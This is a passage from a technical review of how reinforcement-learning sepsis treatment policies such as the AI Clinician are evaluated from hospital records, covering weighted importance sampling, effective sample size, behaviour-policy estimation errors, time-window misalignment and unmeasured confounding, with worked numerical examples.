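The AI Clinician's developers also scored a "zero-drug" policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors, and it beat the clinicians in most of the 500 models. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected that this "does not pass the smell test" and blamed the method of evaluation. Every death counts when researchers score the clinicians' own policy, but a death counts for almost nothing in the AI policy's score if the clinicians treated that patient differently from the AI's advice. A learned policy can therefore raise its score by disagreeing with clinicians about the hardest cases.

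Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, with records divided into one-hour steps. About 40% of these patients died, so the clinicians scored between 15 and 20. The best learned policy scored about 40, which would mean a mortality of roughly 30%. Yet the policy advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour stretch.

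Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the reproduction used a different model and a much smaller group of patients. Choosing only patients who received both drugs also removed the decision about whether to start a drug, which is often the hardest one. They added that one patient's record proves nothing. These are fair points, and the reproduction does not show that the original policy withheld treatment from anyone. But it does suggest that a very similar method can give a high score to a policy that sometimes withholds treatment.

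Komorowski and colleagues agreed with much of the criticism involving the zero-drug policy. They explained that WIS discards every patient who received a drug and so evaluates this policy only on the healthiest patients. But they denied that this happens to the AI policy, which on average recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. They argued that the AI would mostly have recommended no drugs if the evaluation favoured untreated patients. They also reported that clinicians had chosen the AI's recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states.

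This defence shows that the AI policy is not effectively a zero-drug policy, but it does not answer the main objection. Deaths drop out of a policy's score whenever the policy differs from what clinicians did for the patients who died, even if it recommends drugs.

If clinicians chose the recommended dose with probability 0.05 at each of 13 steps, about 1 patient in $10^{17}$ would match the policy throughout. Softening the policy does not help much. Suppose it gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 24 doses. A patient whose doctors departed from the advice at one step then gets a weight about 2,400 times smaller than if they had followed it, assuming they were equally likely to choose either dose. After two departures, the weight is more than five million times smaller.

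The developers also found that, under the clinicians' policy, their simulated population reproduced the observed mortality almost exactly (22.47% against 22.5%). This check covers ordinary care, for which records are plentiful, but not the simulation's predictions for treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

### Why matching doses went with survival

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI's advice does not depend on importance weights, but it is weak independent support for the policy because most of the agreement on vasopressors was agreement to give none. Clinicians gave vasopressors in 17% of steps and the AI would have given them in 30%, so in at least 53% of steps clinicians gave none and the AI advised none. The developers reported close agreement in 58% of steps, so patients received a vasopressor at about the dose the AI advised in at most 5% of steps.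 Patients who need no vasopressor are less sick, and their mortality would have been low whatever the AI had advised.

Gottesman and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that such charts can mislead. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended by a policy they had learned from MIMIC-III. The plot had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality at zero gap. Plots for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

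For the no-treatment policy, the gap is the dose a patient received, so the curve shows that sicker patients receive more drugs and die more often. The other curves look similar because the non-zero levels of the dose grid were quartiles of the doses in the records. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical doses for all but the top level lie close to zero on the chart. Most recommendations, even random ones, therefore look like no treatment on the chart.

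Three of the AI Clinician's five authors (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) also co-wrote that 2018 paper, so people on both sides of the dispute knew of the problem. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, they acknowledged another weakness of the chart, which is that it averages the gap over a patient's stay. A patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little therefore counts as a perfect match. They said the results changed when they added up the absolute gaps instead.

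Jeter and colleagues also pointed out that in MIMIC-III, patients who received much less fluid than the AI advised had nearly twice the mortality, while in eRI a shortfall of as much as 1.2 litres appeared to make no difference. The developers answered that the MIMIC-III test set was small and its curve noisy, and that trials had not settled whether giving less fluid is harmful. Both points may be true, but if so, the curves are weak evidence for the AI's doses.

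### How withholding treatment hides deaths

The earlier evaluation of never treating anyone went wrong because the records held almost no untreated severe patients. The same error arises when a policy withholds treatment only from the sickest. Suppose a database has 800 moderately ill patients and 200 very ill patients, and each needs one treatment decision. Clinicians save 90% of the moderately ill and 40% of the very ill, so their overall survival rate is 80%. The new policy treats the moderately ill exactly as clinicians do, but withholds treatment from the very ill 99% of the time. Only 10% of the very ill survive without treatment, so the new policy's true survival rate is about 74%.

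If clinicians leave one in 1,000 very ill patients untreated, about 82% of databases with 200 such patients will include none who went untreated.

| Group | Patients in the records | Weight each | Total weight | Survival in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 800 | 1 | 800 | 90% |
| Very ill, treated | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 40% |
| Very ill, untreated | 0 | 990 | 0 | none to observe |

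The WIS estimate is about 90 deaths per 1,000 patients, so a policy that would cause 60 extra deaths seems to prevent 100. The 120 deaths among the very ill have a total weight of 120 under the clinicians' policy but only 1.2 under the new one. With more steps, each further decision to treat such a patient multiplies the weight by roughly 0.01 again.

The ESS does not reveal the problem here. It is 804 out of 1,000, which looks excellent, because the 800 moderately ill patients have equal weights and the rest add almost nothing. If the database happens to include one untreated very ill patient, with a weight of 990, the ESS drops to about 3. So although a low ESS shows that an estimate is fragile, an estimate with a high ESS may still be unsound.

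The average of the raw weights is a better clue in this case. It should be close to one but is 0.80 here, because the weights for a fifth of the patients are missing. But this check requires accurate estimates of how often clinicians make rare choices, and errors in those estimates also shift the average.

Deaths can drop out of the evaluation in the same way when a policy treats *more* than clinicians do. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues trained sepsis policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, and more often as death approached. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors about 40% of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain this partly by families' decisions to stop treatment, which were missing from their training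 data. Importance weighting would give almost no weight to deaths that followed the end of vasopressor treatment, because the policy would have continued it. This matters for the AI Clinician's defence, since its policy also recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Its developers had tried to exclude patients whose treatment stopped before death, which would reduce this effect.

### How learning and selection add optimism

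The policies discussed so far were fixed in advance. A learning algorithm searches through many policies for the one with the best outcomes, and chance can make a poor or ordinary policy look good. Suppose two treatments each have a survival rate of 80% for patients in some state, and ten recorded patients received each one. By luck, one group will usually have more survivors than the other. If the algorithm picks the treatment with the better record, the survival rate among its ten patients will average about 87%, although the true rate is 80%. Evaluating the policy on the same records repeats the error.

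The error predictably makes the learned policy look better than it is. The algorithm learns to avoid treatments given to patients who died and to copy treatments given to patients who survived. The policy therefore tends to disagree with clinicians about the patients who died, so importance weighting removes their deaths from the estimate while the survivors keep their weight.

Researchers can avoid much of this optimism by learning policies from one set of patients and evaluating them on another. But some of it returns if they compare many policies on the second set and keep the best. Suppose 40 policies all have a true value of 80, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, which corresponds to an ESS of 64. The highest estimate will be about 91 on average, or about 95 with 500 policies. These figures assume independent errors. In practice, similar policies share patients and errors,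 so the effect is smaller.

Choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, as the AI Clinician's developers did, offers little protection against lucky results when each estimate rests on few patients. Take 500 policies, each with a true survival rate of 80% and each evaluated on a different set of 25 equally weighted patients. The chance that all 25 survived is 0.8²⁵, or about 1 in 260, so about two of the 500 policies will have an estimated survival rate of 100%. The bootstrap redraws from the same 25 survivors, so the confidence interval for these policies has no width and its lower bound is also 100%. Choosing the highest lower bound therefore selects one of these policies.

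The developers plotted the lower bound on the best policy's value against the number of models built. After enough models, it stayed above the upper bound for the clinicians. This curve cannot fall, because it shows a running maximum. Testing the chosen policy on eRI was a stronger check, since luck in the MIMIC-III records does not carry over to other hospitals. But doctors at those hospitals also treat their sickest patients aggressively, so testing on a second database corrects for chance in selecting the policy but not for deaths that lose their weight in both databases.

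### Effective sample size in later work

Volkers and colleagues repeated the AI Clinician's approach with a different treatment to see how reliable the scores were. Their data came from 7,281 patients on ventilators in MIMIC-IV. Every eight hours for up to a week, the policy chose one of five levels of driving pressure, a ventilator setting associated with mortality. They grouped the patients' measurements into 650 states, learned a policy, scored it by WIS on a test set of 1,457 patients, and repeated this 40 times with different random splits.

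After about 20 models, the best policy seemed to beat the clinicians, as in the earlier study. But the 40 estimates had a standard deviation of 53 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and 47.5% of the policies showed no improvement. The researchers then examined one high-scoring policy. Its bootstrap distribution looked good, but two of the 1,457 patients had normalised weights of 0.46 and 0.25, together 71% of the total weight. These two weights limit the ESS to at most 3.7. When the researchers removed the two patients, the estimate became more variable and its lower bound fell. The learned policies and the clinicians agreed on the best action in only 17% of states.

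Volkers and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot learn anything meaningful from such scores, and they recommend reporting the ESS as standard practice. Reporting it would have changed how readers saw the first result, because an apparent improvement over clinicians is very weak evidence when it rests on fewer than four patients.

Disagreement between evaluation methods is another sign of how little the records can tell us about a policy's value. In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, the learned policy seemed to outperform the clinicians under a weighted doubly robust estimate, but not under a weighted estimate that used no outcome model. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers set up the states and rewards. In some cases,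 random policies scored better than learned ones.

One response is to let the policy choose among fewer treatments, so that more patients in the data received each one. Nanayakkara and colleagues used nine actions instead of 25 for this reason. They also shortened the step to one hour, partly to match clinical practice. For importance sampling, having fewer actions makes a match at each step more likely, but shorter steps require more matches. A policy that clinicians match 70% of the time at each four-hour step has a 0.16% chance of a complete match over three days. Even if shorter steps and coarser doses raise agreement to 90% per step, the chance falls to 0.05%, because there are 72 steps instead of 18.

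*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* reports a more direct comparison on sepsis data. The study weighted patients who had received different sequences of treatment and compared the variances of the weighted results. The ratio of these variances diverged by the fourth step with all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and by the fifth with only the five fluid levels. Removing four fifths of the actions delayed the divergence by one step, or four hours.

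The other response is to keep the policy close to recorded care, for instance by limiting it to treatments that clinicians gave often enough. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude in their 2019 guidelines that reinforcement learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and least reliable for discovering new treatments.

Volkers and colleagues tried two ways of doing this during learning. One penalised the policy for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clinicians' behaviour, and the other rewarded it for a high ESS. Evaluation became more reliable, but they found no policy that consistently outperformed the clinicians. The ESS reward did worse on new patients than the divergence penalty. It produced a large ESS without making the policy any more like the clinicians', which is possible because the ESS measures only how equal the weights are. As the example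 of the untreated patients shows, the weights can be nearly equal even when nobody in the records was treated as the policy advises.

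## Estimating what clinicians would have done

Every importance weight divides by the probability that clinicians would choose the treatment the patient received, but hospital records don't include that probability. They might show that a patient started norepinephrine at nine o'clock, but not that clinicians would have started it for 30 out of 100 such patients. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities, known as the behaviour policy, from how similar patients were treated, and an estimate enters the weight at every step of the stay.

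### How errors multiply

Suppose a new policy always recommends one particular dose, and clinicians give that dose 30% of the time. A patient who received it should get a ratio of 1/0.3, or 3.3. If the researchers' model estimates 20% instead, the ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, which is 1.5 times too large. If the same error occurs at each of 18 steps, the patient's weight is too large by a factor of $1.5^{18}$, or about 1,500.

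Weighted importance sampling (WIS) cancels an error that makes every patient's weight too large by the same factor, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The estimate goes wrong when the errors differ between patients. Suppose ten patients match the policy for 18 steps, five of them live, and the true probability that clinicians would choose the matching treatment is 0.30 at every step for all ten. The correct estimate is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the model underestimates that probability by three percentage points for the survivors, giving 0.27, but correctly gives 0.30 for the patients who died, each survivor's weight is 6.7 times too large and the estimate rises to 87.

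Errors that vary at random from step to step partly cancel. If each ratio is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the typical error in their product over 18 steps is a factor of five or six. But if a model's estimate of a patient's treatment is wrong at hour 8, it will often be wrong in the same direction at hour 12, because the patient still has the same illnesses and perhaps the same doctor.

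The relative size of an error matters more than its absolute size. If clinicians give a dose half the time, an estimate that is too low by 0.01 raises the ratio by 2%. If they give it 2% of the time, the same error doubles the ratio. The ratio is therefore most sensitive to errors for rare treatments, which a policy that departs from ordinary care often recommends.

Researchers need a model whose probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that among patients with a 20% predicted chance of receiving a dose, about 20% received it. A model can predict the most likely dose well without being calibrated. Sun and Tang point out that the field has no accepted standard for judging an estimated behaviour policy. They considered calibration when choosing their type of model, but tuned it by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases by their chance of receiving a dose. Halving all the probabilities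 for a dose doubles the importance ratios but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

### Calibration on a map and in sepsis

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how errors in the estimated behaviour policy affect off-policy evaluation, using an artificial task where they knew the true policy. An agent starts in the top left corner of a two-dimensional map and acts for 15 steps. At each step it moves one unit in one of four directions or stays put, and random noise shifts its position. It receives a reward near the top right corner and a penalty near the bottom left.

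The researchers estimated the agent's policy with a *nearest-neighbours* model, which finds the most similar recorded states and counts how often each action occurred in them. They varied the model's accuracy by changing the number of neighbours and the amount of data, and compared the resulting WIS estimates with those based on the true probabilities. An average error of only 0.06 in the probabilities of the recorded actions could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%. If the model estimated 0.24 instead of 0.30 at each of 15 steps, the weight of a matching trajectory would be 28 times too large.

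In sepsis, nobody knows the true probability that a clinician would give each dose, so Raghu and colleagues constructed a reference. For each of 500 test states in each severity band, they found the 150 most similar states in held-out patient data and counted the doses clinicians gave. Their similarity measure gave double weight to features such as lactate, blood pressure and the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24. They then compared each model's probabilities with the reference using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no dose in common.

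| SOFA score | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 5–9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 10–13 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 14–23 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

For the sickest patients, the neural network put about 43% of its probability on the wrong doses. Some of its predictions were overconfident and others were wrong. Modern neural networks are known to be overconfident, partly because of how they are trained. Training raises the probability of whichever dose each patient received. Each patient's exact state usually occurs only once, with one dose, so a flexible network can learn to predict that dose almost perfectly, even when the choice was partly accidental. This is even easier for very sick patients because there are few of them. On a new patient, the network may then give a probability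 of 0.01 to a dose that clinicians choose 10% of the time, which makes the importance ratio ten times too large.

A nearest-neighbours model is less prone to this because its probabilities are frequencies. If 75 of 250 similar patients received a dose, the estimated probability of that dose is 0.3.

However, the comparison favours nearest neighbours because the reference is itself a nearest-neighbours estimate, and a model of the same kind may share its errors. In another test without this weakness, Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups, estimated the clinicians' policy in one group, and evaluated it as a new policy on the other group's records. They could check the result against the average return of the patients who had actually received that care.

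When patients were split at random, the mean squared error of the weighted estimate was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When one group instead contained half of the patients who never received vasopressors and the other contained everyone else, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65, respectively. With a weighted doubly robust estimator, the choice of behaviour model made almost no difference because the outcome model dominated the result.

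These results support nearest neighbours, but the test conditions were fairly easy. The policies in the random split were nearly identical, with a total variation distance of 0.09, and the other pair were 0.29 apart. A learned policy may differ much more from ordinary care. Patients who never received vasopressors were also probably healthier from the start, so their average return reflects their condition as well as their treatment.

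### Choosing a model of clinicians

Researchers who sort patients into clusters can estimate the behaviour policy by counting. With the AI Clinician's 750 clusters, for example, the estimated probability of a given dose is the share of time steps in the cluster at which clinicians gave that dose. The estimate can be badly wrong if clinicians treat patients in the same cluster differently.

Suppose one cluster contains 500 mild and 500 severe cases, and each patient needs a single decision about whether to give a drug.

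| Patients | Chance that clinicians give the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild | 10% | 95% | 93% |
| 500 severe | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Giving the drug to everyone in this cluster of 1,000 patients would save 77.5% of them, and giving it to nobody would save 56.5%. Clinicians treat half of the cluster, so counting gives every patient a 0.5 probability of treatment, and every treated patient gets the same weight. Of the 500 treated patients, 450 are severe cases, and 63.5% of the 500 survive. Of the 500 untreated patients, 450 are mild cases, and 85.7% survive. The estimates therefore wrongly rank treating nobody above treating everyone. A larger database would make the estimates more precise but would not correct their order. The records contain the severity of each case, but the clustering has discarded it.

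Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that, in problems with a single decision, merged records determine a policy's value exactly when, for each action, the merged patient histories all have the same importance weight. The example fails this condition because a treated mild patient should have a weight of 10 and a treated severe patient a weight of 1.1. Even if researchers knew how often clinicians treat each kind of patient, the merged records would be consistent with any survival rate from 35% to 80% under a policy of treating everyone with the drug. Researchers can safely merge patients who differ in many respects, provided the differences don't change the weights.

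Nearest-neighbours models avoid fixed clusters, but they also average over different patients. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) uses 250 neighbours. Sun and Tang's best models used five times the square root of the number of recorded steps, or roughly 900 for their test patients at four-hour steps. Only about 2,500 of those test steps come from patients who died. A very sick patient's 900 neighbours therefore probably include many less sick patients, which shifts the estimated probabilities toward the treatment of milder cases.

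A more flexible model of clinicians' behaviour doesn't necessarily change the result. Matsson and Johansson (2021, *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*) reproduced the AI Clinician's policy and compared it with a policy of never giving drugs. They estimated the behaviour policy with logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a neural network that used only the patient's current state, and a recurrent neural network that also used the patient's history. Apart from logistic regression, the models gave similar results. Both policies appeared to beat the clinicians, and never giving drugs appeared especially good. The agreement between models is weak evidence that these estimates are right, because every model relied on records with hardly any untreated severe patients.

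Matsson and Johansson's model is easier for a doctor to check. It selects ten recorded patient histories as prototypes and predicts a new patient's treatment from the two most similar ones. One prototype patient received low doses of fluid and vasopressor throughout, and another received much more aggressive treatment. Doctors can examine these cases, judge whether the comparison makes sense, and see for which kinds of patient the new policy departs from practice. The model was about as accurate as the others. It can help doctors find where evidence is missing, although it can't supply that evidence.

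If none of a patient's neighbours received the dose that the patient did, counting also gives that dose an estimated probability of zero, and the weight requires division by zero. Researchers often avoid this by smoothing the estimates. For example, *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes the estimated behaviour policy with 5% of a policy that chooses all actions equally often. With 25 possible doses, this would give every dose a probability of at least 0.002, so no single ratio could exceed 500.

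Smoothing makes the estimates more stable by understating how unusual a rare treatment decision is. In the earlier example of a policy that never treats anyone, each untreated severe patient had a weight of 2,000. With 5% smoothing, the weight would be about 400. Deaths among untreated severe patients would count for about a fifth as much as they should, and a larger database would not correct this.

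Some researchers limit the ratios instead. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, estimates the behaviour policy by logistic regression and caps each step's ratio at 10. The weight is the product of these capped ratios, so it can still reach 1,000 after three steps.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), the preprint of Nanayakkara and colleagues' sepsis study, reports no off-policy evaluation. One reason is that importance sampling depends on a known behaviour policy, which human clinicians don't have.

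### Many clinicians in one policy

Hospital records mix the habits of many doctors, although the term "behaviour policy" suggests a single decision-maker. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* lists unmeasured variation in treatment and clinicians' selection of patients among the risks of learning from such data. It adds that changes in practice over time can make sepsis tools less accurate.

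Averaging doctors' habits causes errors even if their patients are identical. Suppose half of the patients have a doctor who gives a vasopressor at 90% of steps, and the other half have a doctor who gives it at 10% of steps. A model that uses only the patient's condition estimates a probability of 0.5 at each step, which implies a 1 in 64 chance of receiving the drug at six steps in a row. The true chance is 27%, because the first doctor's patients often receive it every time. For a policy that always gives the drug, patients who received it at all six steps should have a weight of 3.8, but the model gives them a weight of 64, which is 17 times too large.

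WIS cancels this factor if every stay has the same length. But the error for four-step stays is only a factor of 5, so when stays vary in length, the longer ones get too much influence.

A better model would account for earlier treatment. Once a patient has received the drug, the chance of receiving it at the next step is 82%, because the patient probably has the doctor who uses it freely. Matsson and Johansson's recurrent network could learn patterns like this, but models that use only the current state cannot. No model of the doctors' choices is enough if patients also differ between doctors in ways the records leave out.

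### A measurement taken after the dose

Before estimating probabilities, researchers have to decide which measurements describe the patient's state when the clinician chose a treatment. Most studies cut each patient's stay into fixed windows and summarise the measurements and doses in each one. This can reverse the order of events, so that a measurement taken after a dose is treated as if it came before.

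| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:30 | Mean arterial pressure is 66 mm Hg |
| 08:30 | Pressure falls to 56 |
| 09:00 | A doctor starts norepinephrine |
| 10:00 | Pressure is 70 |
| 11:30 | Pressure is 76 |

The doctor started norepinephrine in response to a pressure of 56, but the average pressure for the window from 08:00 to 12:00 is 67, because two of the three readings came after the drug had begun to work. If researchers use that average as the state and the dose as the action, the doctor appears to have started the drug for a patient whose pressure was above the usual target of 65.

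This *temporal misalignment* distorts the estimated behaviour policy by making clinicians seem to treat patients who don't need treatment. It also distorts the apparent effect of the drug, because the state recorded as coming before the dose already includes much of the improvement. At the bedside, a policy choosing a dose at noon has only measurements from before noon, so it would be applying a relationship between state and dose that never holds there.

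Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, call the use of these later measurements look-ahead bias. They refer readers to *Off by a Beat*, a 2025 workshop paper by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, for a fuller study of the problem. The usual remedy is to pair the measurements from one window with the doses in the next. If $o_k$ is the measurements in window $k$ and $d_k$ is the doses, this replaces the pairs $(o_k, d_k)$ with $(o_k, d_{k+1})$. Sun and Tang use this correction, with a state $s_k$ that summarises all measurements up to the end of window $k$ and an action $a_k$ that is the treatment in window $k+1$.

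### Why misaligned test data hide the error

Testing a policy on new patients doesn't expose misalignment if researchers prepare the new records in the same way. For example, in a simplified case with one decision, 500 of 1,000 patients have low blood pressure at 08:00 and the other 500 have normal pressure. Clinicians give a vasopressor to 400 of the patients with low pressure, and it always restores normal pressure by noon. The researchers use the last reading in the window as the patient's state.

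| Pressure at 08:00 | Treatment | Patients | Recorded state | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Vasopressor | 400 | Normal | 80% |
| Low | None | 100 | Low | 50% |
| Normal | None | 500 | Normal | 95% |

In the misaligned records, no patient with low blood pressure received a vasopressor. Among patients recorded as having normal blood pressure, the 500 untreated patients did better than the 400 treated ones. An algorithm that chooses the treatment with the best recorded outcomes in each state will therefore never give the drug.

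WIS endorses this policy. Clinicians appear to have left 500 of 900 patients with normal pressure untreated, so each of those 500 has a weight of 1.8. They appear to have left all 100 patients with low pressure untreated, so each of these has a weight of 1. The estimated survival rate is

$$\frac{500 \times 1.8 \times 95 + 100 \times 1 \times 50}{1{,}000} = 90.5,$$

compared with 84.5 for the clinicians. The policy's true survival rate is 72.5, because half of the 500 patients with low pressure would die without treatment. A policy that would cause 12 extra deaths per 100 patients appears to prevent 6.

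The usual checks reveal no problem. The weights average exactly one, the effective sample size (ESS) is 581 out of 1,000, and clinicians sometimes gave each treatment that the policy recommends. A second hospital's records would give the same result if processed the same way. If researchers instead used the pressure at 08:00 as the state, each untreated patient with low pressure would have a weight of 5, and the estimate would be the correct 72.5.

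### What the correction costs

Moving the doses one window later keeps measurements taken after a dose out of the state before it, but can also leave out the measurements that prompted the dose. In the timeline above, the state for the 08:00 to 12:00 dose would come from the previous window, where the last pressure was 66. The reading of 56 that led the doctor to start norepinephrine would be treated as if it came after the drug.

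*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), the published version of Frost and colleagues' study, measures how often this happens with insulin. The researchers identified clinicians' responses to glucose readings in 12,238 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV who received continuous insulin. They found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or a stop, typically 8 minutes later.

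Grouping the data into windows reversed the order of events in more than 70% of cases. The share was already high with one-hour windows and rose with longer ones. The delays between events explain this, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and combined separate insulin decisions into one.

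Schulam and Saria (2018) argued in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* that dividing records into windows and averaging within them biases models for decision-making, which they describe as a form of confounding. The practice remains common. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that used offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, and 43 had converted their data to regular time intervals. Only three of the 50 had tested their policies on people in a prospective trial.

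To find out how much harm this does, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. They used 18 of its 30 virtual patients for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. A partly trained reinforcement-learning program acted as the clinician, resetting the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours. This produced 10 million recorded transitions.

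The researchers trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions with two-hour windows, four-hour windows, or a separate decision every 10 minutes. They trained each combination 50 times and used the resulting policies to treat the virtual test patients. With four-hour windows, every algorithm performed worse than the simulated clinician and up to 60% worse than it did with the original records. The two algorithms designed to improve on the clinician did so when trained on the original records.

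Offline estimates on the grouped data did not show this. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation, which predicts a policy's future reward with a trained model. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour windows, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results in the simulator. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the original data and for the data with a decision every 10 minutes.

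The size of the effect in real intensive care is uncertain. The simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas doctors often act within minutes when a patient gets worse. The simulator also provided only a few measurements, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the information than it would from a full hospital record. Frost and colleagues did not test importance sampling, which is hard to use with continuous doses. But the simulation does show that correcting for look-ahead bias is not enough, because the grouped data already included that correction.

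### How long a step should be

Shorter time steps keep events closer to their true order but divide each stay into more steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 MIMIC-III stays, in which 5.9% of patients died. They defined fluid doses by the hour, so that each dose level meant the same rate at every step length, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The table gives the results on test patients for policies learned and evaluated at the same step length, using a nearest-neighbours behaviour policy.

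| Step length | WIS score (95% interval) | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2 (92.6–97.1) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 306 |

The clinicians scored 94.1, which lies inside all four intervals. The scores rise as the ESS falls, which may reflect the evaluation rather than better treatment. Sun and Tang found during model selection that policies with a small ESS scored close to 100 and that scores fell as the ESS grew.

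They made a fairer comparison by evaluating each policy at every step length. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, for example, they repeated its dose for four steps. On one-hour data, the policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps scored 95.8 and 96.3, and the eight-hour policy scored 93.3, with an ESS of about 50 in each case. On four-hour data, all four policies scored within 0.6 points of each other. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. But the advantage is small compared with the uncertainty. Only one of the 16 combinations of learned and tested step length had an interval entirely above the clinicians' score, by 0.03 points.

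The choice of behaviour model had a clearer effect on stability. Sun and Tang also learned policies using a neural network to model clinicians, then evaluated them with nearest neighbours. The ESS on test patients fell below their limit in 9 of 16 combinations, compared with 2 of 16 when they used nearest neighbours for both. One of these policies scored 96.9 with an ESS of 2.2. They did not report evaluations based on the neural network because those had a low ESS. However, a higher ESS does not show that the nearest-neighbours probabilities are correct, because averaging over hundreds of patients makes the weights more even whether or not they become more accurate.

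Comparisons of step lengths also depend on how researchers limit the weights. Sun and Tang capped the product of the ratios at $1.438^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so that longer sequences could have larger weights. For an 80-hour record, the cap is about 1,400 with four-hour steps and about 4 trillion with one-hour steps, which in practice hardly limits the weights.

Short time steps can also make one decision count as several. Suppose a doctor sets an infusion rate that clinicians choose 30% of the time, and leaves it unchanged for four hours. With one-hour steps, a behaviour model that ignores the previous dose may assign that rate a probability of 0.3 at each step. If the new policy recommends the same rate throughout, the patient's weight is 123 instead of 3.3. Including earlier doses in the state, as Sun and Tang do, lets the model learn that clinicians usually keep the previous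 rate.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of decisions. They use a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which each decision has its own duration. If decision $k$ lasts $\Delta t_k$, the method adds up the rewards during that time and discounts later rewards by $\gamma^{\Delta t_k}$ instead of by a fixed amount per step. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) had proposed the approach for medical data in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, but only one of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

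The simulator recorded every decision, including those that left the insulin rate unchanged. Hospital records usually show when a clinician changed a dose, but often not when one examined the patient and decided to change nothing. If a patient never received a vasopressor, the record may not show when a doctor considered it. Researchers who stop using fixed windows still have to decide when those decisions took place, and each decision they add or leave out changes the number of ratios in the patient's importance weight.

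## Reasons for treatment that the records leave out

A model of clinicians' choices can use only what the hospital recorded. Doctors also act on what they see at the bedside and hear from patients, and staff rarely enter much of this in a form that researchers can use. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so an illness such as undiagnosed heart failure can affect both their care and their survival without appearing in the data (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*). Such an illness is an unmeasured confounder.

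### One hundred patients who look alike

Suppose 100 patients had identical records when doctors decided whether to give a vasopressor. Doctors gave 90 of them a high dose, and 45 of those died. They gave the other 10 no vasopressor, and 2 of those died. Overall mortality was 47%.

Doctors withheld the drug from 1 patient in 10, so a researcher evaluating a policy of never treating gives each untreated patient an importance weight of 10 and each treated patient a weight of zero. The estimated mortality is 20%, and never treating appears to save 27 lives per 100 patients.

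But suppose the doctors left those 10 untreated because they could see that the patients were recovering, and that 70% of the other 90 would have died without the drug. Under a policy of never treating, 63 of the 90 would die, along with 2 of the 10, for a mortality of 65%. The policy would cause 18 extra deaths per 100 patients.

A larger database would not help. With 100,000 such patients treated in the same way, the estimate would still be 20%, with a very narrow confidence interval. The estimated behaviour policy is correct, because 1 in 10 patients with this record went untreated. Reweighting on other recorded variables cannot separate the recovering patients from the rest, because all 100 have the same values.

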